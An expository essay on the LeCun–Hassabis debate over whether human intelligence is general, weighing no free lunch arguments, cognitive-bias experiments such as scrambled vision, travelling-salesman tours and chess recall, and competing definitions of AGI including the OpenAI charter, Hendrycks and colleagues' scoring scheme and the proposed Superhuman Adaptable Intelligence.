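People solve unfamiliar problems partly through useful bias and partly through wide experience, as AI systems do. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, argued publicly over whether that makes human intelligence general. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that people are highly specialised without noticing it. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

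According to The Decoder, LeCun said that people are bad at chess and Go compared with machines because we can't hold enough positions in memory to search widely through the possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. LeCun has also long argued that we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, so we judge our own generality only by the tasks we can imagine.

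Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He used "general" to mean able, in principle, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also used the chess example as evidence that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

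Elon Musk made the same objection as Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in 2026 that they had not confused the two kinds of intelligence, because people have neither. They also reject two common arguments for calling people general, that an average educated adult can do many different things and that humanity can produce a specialist for any task. They say both arguments are circular, because they depend on a definition of generality based on what people can do.

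The same paper says that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The two sides therefore agree about much of what people can do, and disagree mainly about which arguments show that this ability is general or specialised.

### Counting functions

LeCun made his most mathematical argument in a 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either active or inactive, a rule for recognising a pattern is a function that takes a million yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

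With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* possible patterns, and a function gives each pattern one of two answers, so there are 2^(2^*n*) functions. For three inputs there are 256, the number of ways to label the eight kinds of oatmeal. For ten inputs there are about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and for a million inputs there are 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun gave the last figure as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns, so the fraction of functions the cortex can compute is even smaller than he said.

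But the same is true of every finite system. A system with *B* bits of memory has at most 2^*B* states, and each state fixes at most one function, so it can represent at most 2^*B* functions. Once 2^*n* exceeds *B*, it can't represent every function, and with a few more inputs the fraction it can represent is practically zero.

| System | Assumed memory in bits | Inputs at which some functions no longer fit |
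|---|---|---|
| A mouse | 10¹³ | 44 |
| A person | 10¹⁶ | 54 |
| Eight billion people together | 8 × 10²⁵ | 87 |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 266 |

The memory figures for brains are guesses, but an error by a factor of a thousand would change the last column by only about ten. With a million inputs, the share is effectively zero for all four systems. If a share this small makes people specialised, then any possible machine is specialised too, and the measure does not distinguish people from mice.

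In an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun claims that no intelligence can be completely general. He bases this on the no free lunch theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is right if every possible labelling of the data counts as a task. If a learner has to give each of 1,000 unseen cases one of two labels, then whatever it predicts, it will get at least 60 per cent of the cases right under fewer than one in a billion of the possible labellings. But nearly all the labellings on which it fails look like the results of coin flips, so failing on them does not make a learner specialised.

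LeCun makes a related point about gas in a container. Physicists describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat everything else about its molecules as heat. He told Fridman that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. Human intelligence would have a real gap if this were true and some other learner could find the structure, but there is nothing to miss if the movements are random. The number of possible functions doesn't help us decide whether the movements are structured or random.

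### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun gave Fridman a better argument that human intelligence is specialised, a thought experiment in which someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects its million fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. Signals from two neighbouring points in the world would then reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun predicts that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

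The task here has a structure that can be learned. Writing down the order of the fibres takes about 18 million bits, or a little over two megabytes, and every glance supplies up to a million bits of evidence about it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a computer could reconstruct the layout by recording which fibres tend to be active together. A learner that began with no assumptions about which fibres were neighbours would find the scrambled images no harder than ordinary ones. If the child failed, we could therefore attribute the failure to the way the brain is wired.

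Nobody has tested LeCun's prediction by scrambling a person's optic nerve. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down for about a week, and he learned to move around fairly well. His adaptation shows flexibility, but it does not contradict the prediction, because an inverted image still keeps neighbouring points together, whereas scrambling the nerve would separate them.

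### What universality in principle leaves out

Hassabis's claim about Turing machines is true of a person with unlimited paper and patience. Alan Turing based his machine on what a human clerk does when calculating by hand, and a person who knows the rules can carry out each of its steps. A brain without paper has a finite memory, which is one reason Hassabis calls brains only approximate Turing machines. Unlike the function count, his claim does distinguish people from mice, because a mouse can't follow an unfamiliar list of written instructions.

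Being able to run any program doesn't distinguish people from a cheap computer chip, which can do the same with enough extra memory. This ability also doesn't determine how many examples a learner needs to find the right program.

A learner that memorises the answer to each case and guesses on new ones can learn any function of 30 yes-or-no inputs, given enough time, memory and data, so within that range it meets Hassabis's description. But 30 inputs have about a billion combinations, and seeing each one once, at one per second, takes 34 years. For 40 inputs it takes about 35,000 years. If the answer always equals the seventh input, a learner that tries the simplest rules first will usually find this after about ten random examples, because its bias towards simple rules makes the task easy. The memoriser has no such bias, so although it can also learn the function in principle, it is still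 guessing on almost every new case at that point.

Science and the 747 are better evidence for Hassabis's view than the comparison between brains and Turing machines, because people produced them with limited time and data. They are evidence of broad competence, the fourth sense of "general", whether or not brains have anything in common with Turing machines.

Yampolskiy suggests a way to prove that a particular task is learnable, but not by people. We could estimate how quickly an average person takes in information while learning the task, and then work out whether 120 years would be enough to learn it. The proof would succeed if 120 years were too short but a much faster computer could learn the task in seconds. The calculation for 40 inputs has this form, although no computer could learn that function in seconds if its only source of data produced one example per second.

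### What losing at chess shows

Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat them at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system which divides limited resources among many tasks will lose to one that devotes them all to a few. By their own reasoning, a general intelligence of limited size should lose at chess to a specialised chess machine, so people's losses to such machines can't be evidence that human intelligence is not general. An inability to learn chess would be evidence, but children often learn to play in a few days, whereas the chess machine will never learn draughts.

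Chess is another problem for their claim that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, algebra or flying a helicopter. If these tasks fall within the range because they draw on older skills such as planning and judging distances, then so does anything else people can do by combining those skills. That range is so wide that "specialised" becomes a much weaker description of human intelligence.

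Moravec's paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven. Yampolskiy quotes Moravec's description of human ability as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. In this description, computers are like a rising flood that covers the lowlands first. We therefore shouldn't judge how much computation a task needs by how hard it feels. But this unevenness doesn't show that human abilities cover a narrow range, because people can do some arithmetic and memorisation, and can do more with a pencil.

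### Paper, tools and other people

Yampolskiy opens his case against human generality with tasks such as multiplying 317 by 913, which most people can't do in their heads. On paper it takes about a minute and gives 289,421. He also quotes a passage in which Chollet mentions multiplying ten-digit numbers, which overloads human working memory. A patient twelve-year-old could do this on paper with a hundred single-digit products and some careful addition, performing every step and using the paper only to store the results.

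Writing can also help people get around a bias. Suppose a lamp is connected to 30 switches, only some of which affect it, and it is on whenever an odd number of those are up. Hardly anyone would discover this rule by watching, because flipping any one of the switches that matter turns the lamp on or off. But each observation gives a simple equation in odd and even numbers, and 40 random observations are nearly always enough to determine which switches matter. Someone who suspects a rule of this kind and can solve simultaneous equations could identify those switches on paper in an afternoon.

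The abilities of calculators and chess engines are harder to credit to their users. If we did, anyone with a phone would count as a superhuman chess player, and LeCun's $30 gadget would be evidence for human generality. It seems more reasonable to credit the engine's designers with designing it, which is a different task from playing chess and probably a better sign of wide ability.

Some tools turn a problem into one that suits human biases. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that people can't match the echolocation of animals, but a fishing boat's sonar converts echoes into a picture, which people are good at interpreting. Chollet says that people can't handle four or more dimensions. Engineers still work on such problems, using equations and flat charts that show two or three dimensions at a time, though they may miss patterns that would be obvious to a mind that could see all the dimensions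 at once.

Division of labour further widens the range of what people can do together, without widening any one person's abilities. Nobody who worked on the 747 could have designed every part of it, and someone who spends years learning medicine can't use those years to learn plumbing. Yampolskiy thinks a single AI that combined existing narrow systems might outperform any individual person across all domains, but perhaps not humanity considered as one agent. He also notes that people can't easily transfer their skills to one another, whereas a single program might contain them all.

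When Hassabis cites brains in one sentence and aircraft in the next, he moves from the individual brain to society, which has a much wider range. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that defining generality as whatever humanity manages to do would be circular. But we can specify a range of tasks without mentioning people, such as predicting eclipses, curing infections and building flying machines, and then ask who or what can do them.

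### A video game without its cues

Achievements like these show what people can learn, but not what prior knowledge they use to learn it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, studied this by making versions of one game that each hid a type of visual information players could otherwise use. If a ladder no longer looks like a ladder, for instance, players can't tell by looking at it that they can climb it.

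Hiding some of this knowledge increased the time people needed to solve the game, from two minutes to over twenty in the most extreme comparison in the paper's summary. The most general expectations were critical, such as that a scene contains objects that matter and that things that look alike will behave alike.

A tenfold slowdown shows how much of the players' speed came from expectations that suit our world. People could still solve the game without the usual cues, but this doesn't show that they could learn without any bias, because the altered game still had a stable layout and predictable responses to the keys, and its players were used to both. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, whose games show coloured shapes on a grid and so give a head start to anyone who expects to find objects.

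### Short tours and long tours

The travelling salesman problem gives a sharper test, because a small change in the instructions can remove the help that a bias provides. Ten points on a page have 181,440 possible round trips, and twenty have about 61 quadrillion. *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996) tested the idea that a problem's difficulty depends on the number of points inside the outer boundary, not on the total number of points. Participants looked for the shortest trip through 10 points in one experiment and 20 in another. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) describes a model that starts from the boundary and works inwards.

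People find tours through a set of points that are close to the shortest while examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, presented at a conference in May 2026, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues attributed this mainly to perception. People group the points into clusters within larger clusters, then refine the route from its overall shape down to the details. It is still unclear how much deliberate planning they also do.

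Chollet uses the problem to argue that human abilities depend on inborn biases. He says that when people have to find the longest path instead of the shortest, their performance drops below that of a very simple rule, always going to the farthest unvisited point. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet cites MacGregor and Ormerod's 1996 paper for this, but the summary of that paper describes a search for the shortest path and mentions no such comparison.

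The finding is real and apparently comes from a later paper. *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) reports two experiments that compared the two tasks. Participants were significantly better at finding short tours than long ones, and on the long tours they did significantly worse than the farthest-point rule.

The corners of a rectangle measuring 3 by 4 show how the rule works. There are only three round trips, with lengths of 14, 16 and 18. Following the rule leads first to the opposite corner (a distance of 5), then along a long side (4), across the other diagonal (5) and back along the other long side (4), which gives the longest trip, 18. The shortest trip follows the edge. On a flat page, the shortest trip never needs to cross itself and long trips tend to cross themselves repeatedly, so a person can reject many bad trips at a glance.

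Both tasks are equally hard for a program that checks every possible tour, since it only has to keep the longest tour instead of the shortest. The gap in human performance therefore reflects something about people. Chronicle and colleagues consider it consistent with a specific, inherent ability to find short routes. Practice could also explain it, because people look for short routes all their lives and have almost no reason to look for long ones. An experiment that gave people weeks of practice at finding long tours would help settle this.

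*Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2008) reports that results on the shortest-tour problem agree well between laboratories, except on whether some people are reliably better at it than others. One research group repeatedly found no such differences. Another found them, and also found that people's tours were related to their performance on other cognitive tasks. If the second group is right, finding short tours draws partly on abilities that people also use for other tasks.

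### Rules that drift towards straight lines

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) made a bias visible by letting it accumulate from one person to the next. Participants learned how the length of one bar on a screen depended on the length of another, then predicted new lengths. Each person's predictions became the training examples for the next person in a chain of nine. The chains started with a rising straight line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of lengths. Nearly all of them ended with a rising straight line, whatever they started with.

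Griffiths and Kalish had already worked out why such a chain should reveal what its members expect. Suppose everyone in a chain initially gives a straight rule a probability of 0.8 and a curved rule 0.2. Examples look straight 70 per cent of the time if the rule is straight and 30 per cent of the time if it is curved. By Bayes's theorem, a learner gives the straight rule a probability of about 0.90 after seeing straight-looking examples, and still gives it 0.63 after seeing curved-looking ones.

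If each learner picks a rule at random with these probabilities, and the original rule was curved, the first learner picks the straight rule with probability

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 ≈ 0.71.

The probability is about 0.79 for the second learner and then settles at 0.80. A chain that starts with a straight rule settles at the same value, so the original rule has no lasting effect. The final value reflects only what the learners believed before they saw any data.

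However, the experiment can exaggerate a bias. If the learners always chose the more probable rule, every one of them would choose the straight line, and a preference of 80 per cent would look like certainty. People can also learn curves when they have enough examples. The chains show which rules people tend to prefer when the data fit more than one, just as most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8.

### Concepts with short descriptions

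Jacob Feldman (2000) measured a different preference for simplicity. He taught people 76 concepts that sorted objects by three or four yes-or-no features, and tested how well they had learned them. He also looked for the shortest formula that defines each concept using only "and", "or" and "not", and measured its length by counting how many times features appear in it. People made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas.

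The bowls of oatmeal illustrate his measure. If the tasty bowls are the hot ones, the shortest formula mentions a feature once. If they are the bowls that are hot or bright but not both, it mentions features four times, because the formula is "hot and not bright, or bright and not hot". If they are the bowls with an odd number of the three features, it mentions features ten times.

If "odd" were a basic word, the last concept would have a very short definition, and a learner that used it might find the concept easy. Feldman's choice of "and", "or" and "not" is a choice of reference machine, but we can test this one against people's mistakes, so the results are evidence about which descriptions are short for humans.

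A concept that requires at least two of the three features needs five mentions, one more than "hot or bright but not both", so it should be slightly harder to learn. But Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that this difference depends on the instructions and often disappears. One explanation is that the bowls with at least two of the features also resemble one another, which helps people who judge by overall similarity. People probably have more than one bias, and the task affects which they use.

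### What chess masters remember

A bias can also come from practice. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, and a beginner about four. With pieces placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. They proposed that masters have learned thousands of groups of pieces, which random positions rarely contain.

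When Simon and Fernand Gobet reviewed later experiments in 1996, they found that the advantage of stronger chess players does not usually disappear completely with random positions. They still remember these somewhat better than weaker players do, though the difference is much smaller than for real positions. A meta-analysis by Giovanni Sala and Gobet (2017) found the same effect in several fields of expertise, with an average correlation of 0.41 between skill and recall of random material. Their explanation is that some small familiar patterns occur by chance even in random material, and experts know more of them.

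Like a convolutional network on scrambled images, a chess master loses most of the advantage when the usual structure is missing. Unlike the network, whose bias is built in, the master acquired a specialised bias through years of play, and someone who spends those years on music or medicine acquires a different one. Goldfeder and colleagues take a similar view when they describe human ability as specialised adaptation. But a learner that can acquire so many different specialisations has a wide range, whether or not we call it general.

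### Strong biases and a wide range

These experiments are better evidence that people have strong biases than that they can learn a wide range of tasks, because the researchers chose the tasks to expose particular preferences. None of them drew tasks at random from a stated range and measured how quickly people learned each one. We have to rely more on history to judge how wide human ability is. Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Evolution had little opportunity to shape the brain for it, yet most adults can now read.

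People can have a strong bias and still learn a wide range of tasks. Without a bias, nobody could have learned to read. The preferences found in the experiments are also broad. They favour objects, short routes, straight lines and brief descriptions, which helps with many tasks because nearby things in the world are usually related and simple patterns are common.

Hassabis is therefore right that people are general in the sense of being broadly competent, and LeCun is right that this competence depends on assumptions that suit our world and fail elsewhere. It remains uncertain how far this competence extends to learnable tasks unlike anything in human experience. Researchers could investigate this by giving people and computer learners the same examples of tasks with simple rules but unfamiliar structure, such as tasks using pictures whose pixels are all scrambled in the same way, and comparing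 how many examples each needs. They would have to report people's results with and without pencil and paper separately, because on some of these tasks having pencil and paper could matter more than differences between people.

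## Do the theorems show that the term AGI is incoherent?

LeCun's case against human generality, which Hassabis rejected, also counts against the term "artificial general intelligence", since most definitions of AGI use people as the standard. The argument from the theorems to the incoherence of the term has four steps:

1. Averaged over all logically possible tasks with equal weight, no learner does better than any other.
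2. A general intelligence would have to do better than other learners on that average.
3. So no general intelligence can exist.
4. So the term "AGI" is incoherent.

Step 1 of the argument is Wolpert's theorem about unseen cases. The argument fails at step 2, a claim about the word "general", because hardly anyone uses "AGI" to mean a learner with the best average performance when all possible tasks are weighted equally. AISafety.info points out that the tasks that pull a learner's average down to chance may be random sequences or ones designed to trick it. An AGI can fail at those and still be an AGI.

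Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true. No program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But "a program that shortens every file" is a clear description, and we have to understand it to prove that no program fits it.

Impossibility is only one of four charges against the term, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Charge | Assumption | Where it breaks |
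|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | A general system must do better than others on the uniform average | Hardly any definition requires this |
| AGI is a contradiction | A system that covers only some tasks isn't general | People call many things general that cover only some cases |
| AGI is undefined | The term means nothing until someone states a range of tasks | This is largely true of the bare term, but several definitions do state a range |
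| AGI is useless as a goal | Specialised systems are always a better investment | This depends on costs, which the theorems don't cover |

### Richards and the tasks people care about

Blake Richards, a researcher at McGill University and the Montreal AI institute Mila, defended a careful version of the argument in a 2022 podcast interview. He said that if AGI means a system that is literally good at anything, the no free lunch theorem proves that it can't exist, because any learner must be bad at some things or mediocre at everything.

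A forecaster that always gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2 is mediocre at everything in this sense, because its error is 1/2 on every task. This doesn't describe a doctor who is also a fair carpenter, because that person does far better than guessing at both medicine and carpentry.

Richards himself added that the theorem concerns all possible tasks, including some bizarre ones, and that these are very different from the tasks people care about. He said there was no mathematical proof for this narrower set. He accepted that people show their own level of generality is possible, and he did not rule out a somewhat more general machine. But he doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, develop new materials and also chat about a grandmother's latest visit.

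He based that doubt on experimental results. Language models had transferred what they learned to related tasks, but he saw no convincing evidence of transfer to arbitrary ones. He also cited DeepMind's Gato, a single network for games, robotics and conversation. He interpreted the results as showing that training within one domain still helped more with new tasks in that domain than training on everything did.

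In online discussions of the interview, one reader objected that Richards had ruled out something nobody wanted. The reader argued that abilities in the areas Richards listed need not trade off against each other, because people are better than apes at all of them and polymaths are better at all of them than the average person. Another reader considered the Gato result trivial, because a learner with a fixed number of training examples will gain more from relevant ones. A third argued that people specialise because their brains are limited, but a machine with twice the capacity could be an expert in two fields.

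One reader defended Richards, saying that he had talked about different levels of generality and had allowed for AI at least as general as people. That reading seems fair, but it means his view hardly depends on the theorem. His prediction of separate systems depends on how well learning transfers between domains and how many resources capacity requires.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues go further than Richards and argue that every existing definition of AGI fails at least one of three tests. A definition must be *feasible*, meaning that something could satisfy it in theory. It must be *consistent*, meaning that if it is presented as a definition of generality, the system it describes must really be general. And it must be *assessable*, with a clear measure of progress. The definitions they test differ in whether a system must do tasks or be able to learn them,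 and in whether those tasks are all tasks, all important tasks, or only those people can do.

They reject as infeasible definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They start with the no free lunch theorem but then restate it as a point about energy. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

This claim differs from the theorem, which applies even to learners with unlimited energy. It also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. But a child who learns to carry digits can add any two whole numbers, so a single lesson covers infinitely many sums. The conclusion is right if "everything computable" includes every computable sequence, but Putnam's argument supports it better, by showing how to build, for any given program, a computable sequence that the program fails to predict.

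Most of the other definitions fail on consistency. For example, Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this leaves out physical tasks and everything people can't do. Chollet's definition fails because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

No definition of a general system can pass both of the first two tests, because a definition that covers every task is infeasible and one that covers fewer is inconsistent. The verdict therefore follows from a decision to use "general" only for systems that cover everything, and no discovery about AI could change it.

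The paper argues that this is more than a dispute about words, because the words name the goal of a whole field, and people who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate humans. This is a good reason for that goal to include useful tasks that people can't do, but it doesn't show that a narrower definition contradicts itself.

The third test concerns measurement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing a random sample of tasks would be enough to assess this, though agreeing on a list of tasks to sample from is harder. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nobody can assess it, because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. But if a system outperforms people on 600 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a list of paid work, it very likely outperforms them on between 57 and 63 per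 cent of the whole list.

Their table of failed definitions lists the charter's sentence twice. In one entry they credit it to another group of researchers and call it inconsistent, and in the other they credit it to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess. A definition can have both faults, but the first credit appears to be a mistake.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The definition in the paper's summary is slightly less demanding, because the system has to outperform people only at important human tasks.

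SAI is in one way more feasible than definitions that require a system to do everything at once. A system can forget how to weld before it learns accounting, so it needs less memory. But requiring a system to learn tasks rather than do them can't by itself avoid the no free lunch theorem, because the theorem is about learning. SAI avoids it by excluding useless tasks, which other definitions can also do.

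The literal requirement to exceed people at *any* human task is also too strong. Many people play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can get better results than they do. A machine could play faster, but then the definition would have to specify that speed counts.

A machine that met the requirement and kept all its skills would also satisfy Hassabis's definition of AGI. So if such a machine is feasible, AGI as he defines it is feasible too.

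SAI passes the consistency test because its name doesn't contain the word "general". But a system that can adapt only to useful tasks can't adapt to everything, so if covering only a subset of tasks makes "general" a contradiction, it should make "adaptable" one too.

The greatest difficulty is assessing systems. Suppose system A learns accounting in one hour and welding in 100, while system B takes ten hours to learn either. If both skills count equally, B is faster, with an average of 10 hours against 50.5. If accounting has 95 per cent of the weight, A is faster, with an average of about 6 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined utility, and consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument. But without a definition, one can't tell from their measure which of these two systems is closer to SAI.

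The proposal is still useful because it draws attention to how quickly a system learns, which a list of existing skills can miss, and includes tasks that no person can do. These are reasons to prefer one range of tasks and one kind of success over others. SAI is a demanding form of broad competence, the fourth sense of "general".

### Folding proteins and folding laundry

The practical argument for specialised AI is stronger than the argument that the term AGI is incoherent. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made major progress in predicting protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that task. They argue that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

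They also accept computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on experts' knowledge of a field. They think specialisation will still be useful, because although future designers may need to know less about proteins, the systems they build will still benefit from working only on proteins.

However, they make an exception for a system that sends each request to a specialised part of itself. A switch could read each request and send it to either a protein specialist or a laundry specialist, and the combination would do both jobs as well as the separate machines. It would need more memory, but choosing the right part takes little information, just as Goldblum and colleagues could pick one of 100 million models with 27 bits. The theorems don't determine whether we should call this one general system or two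 specialised ones.

Building such systems together is cheaper if they have enough in common. Suppose a specialist system costs 10 million dollars to train, so ten cost 100 million. If half of each system's training is the same in every field, a shared base and ten specialised parts would cost 5 + 10 × 5 = 55 million. If only a tenth is the same, the total would be 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 million, and interference between the tasks could easily outweigh the saving. In either case, a company that wants only protein structures has no reason to pay for the other nine fields. Whether AGI is a good goal may therefore depend on the project.

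### Definitions that state their range

Several definitions of AGI specify which tasks count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

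GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so these scores don't cover more recent models.

The equal weights are a choice, and they affect the scores. If only knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing counted, GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30, or 97 per cent. But the weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, because as long as every ability has some weight, a system needs full marks on all ten to score 100.

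*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with naming a precise comparison group, but points out that it doesn't state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on human intelligence tests. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed levels of AGI in 2023, which separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. At their "competent" level, an AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues call such a system impossible with finite resources. But a large firm with an expert for each kind of task performs at this level with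 finite resources, so the question is whether one machine could do so with a reasonable amount of resources.

| Definition | Tasks | Standard | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult, on all ten | Whether prompted performance is enough |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | The exact list of tasks |
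| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than people at most of it | How to count the work, and in which year |
| SAI, from Goldfeder and colleagues | All human tasks and other useful ones | Able to learn to exceed people | Which tasks are useful |

These definitions cover different systems. A machine that did most paid work better than people but remembered nothing from one day to the next could meet OpenAI's definition but not the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. A machine with exactly the abilities of one well-educated adult would meet theirs but not OpenAI's, because it would be no better than surgeons at surgery or plumbers at plumbing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is about human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

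The missing details can also change whether a machine counts as an AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable kinds of work and a machine outperforms people at 60 of them. If people then invent 50 new kinds of equally valuable work at which they are better, the machine's share falls to 60 of 150, or 40 per cent. Unless we had specified which year's work counts, the machine would stop being an AGI by OpenAI's definition without having changed. Majumdar makes the range of tasks part of his definition of AGI to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

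### Has AGI already arrived?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for strong performance in each of several domains, but don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability.

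Chen and colleagues divide their evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual people for human. The second tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that the best models meet the first two, and that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

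If Chen and colleagues are right about the second tier, Richards was too pessimistic in expecting conversation and science to need separate systems. His doubts about systems that also control robots would be unaffected. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' comment as a sign of how confused the term AGI has become, and reply that language alone isn't enough. They mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose severe physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

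The same reasoning might excuse GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, since a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would give someone who could store no new memories at most 90 points, which is a failing score. Both groups compare machines with individual people, but Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability, while the other group accepts strong performance across many domains, so they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

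In another reply to the comment, the writer objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs alone. The writer argues that we formed our idea of intelligence from people, whose minds we don't fully understand, whereas engineers built the models on known principles. This is an objection to calling the models intelligent at all. It would apply equally to a program that only played chess, so it doesn't help decide whether the models are general.

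*Turing cycles* (2026) instead criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because some definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, require much more than the intelligence of one person. One online reply to Richards compared generality to being a cat, which people can recognise without a definition. That comparison is less convincing now, because people disagree about whether the same language models are AGI, while they rarely disagree about whether an animal is a cat.

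### A proof about learning to behave like people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to rule out human-like AI with another mathematical argument, which does not rely on the uniform average. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for anyone to do it in realistic situations.

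They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program, below some maximum size, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If it takes *n* bits to describe a situation, the advantage over chance can be as small as 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, that is one in a million. The method doesn't have to succeed every time.

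The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- some small, fast program predicts every label correctly;
- no program of that size predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip.

The puzzle is to find out whether a good program exists for labelling a given set of strings. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always do this. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could use it to solve the puzzle. We would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If one did clearly better than chance, a good program must exist, and otherwise it probably doesn't. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude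 that Dr Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof changes the data. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the puzzle can contain any data that a fast program could generate. A method could, without contradiction, learn human behaviour well and fail on the puzzle. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

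Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. We could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no one can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires comparing an image's average brightness with a threshold.

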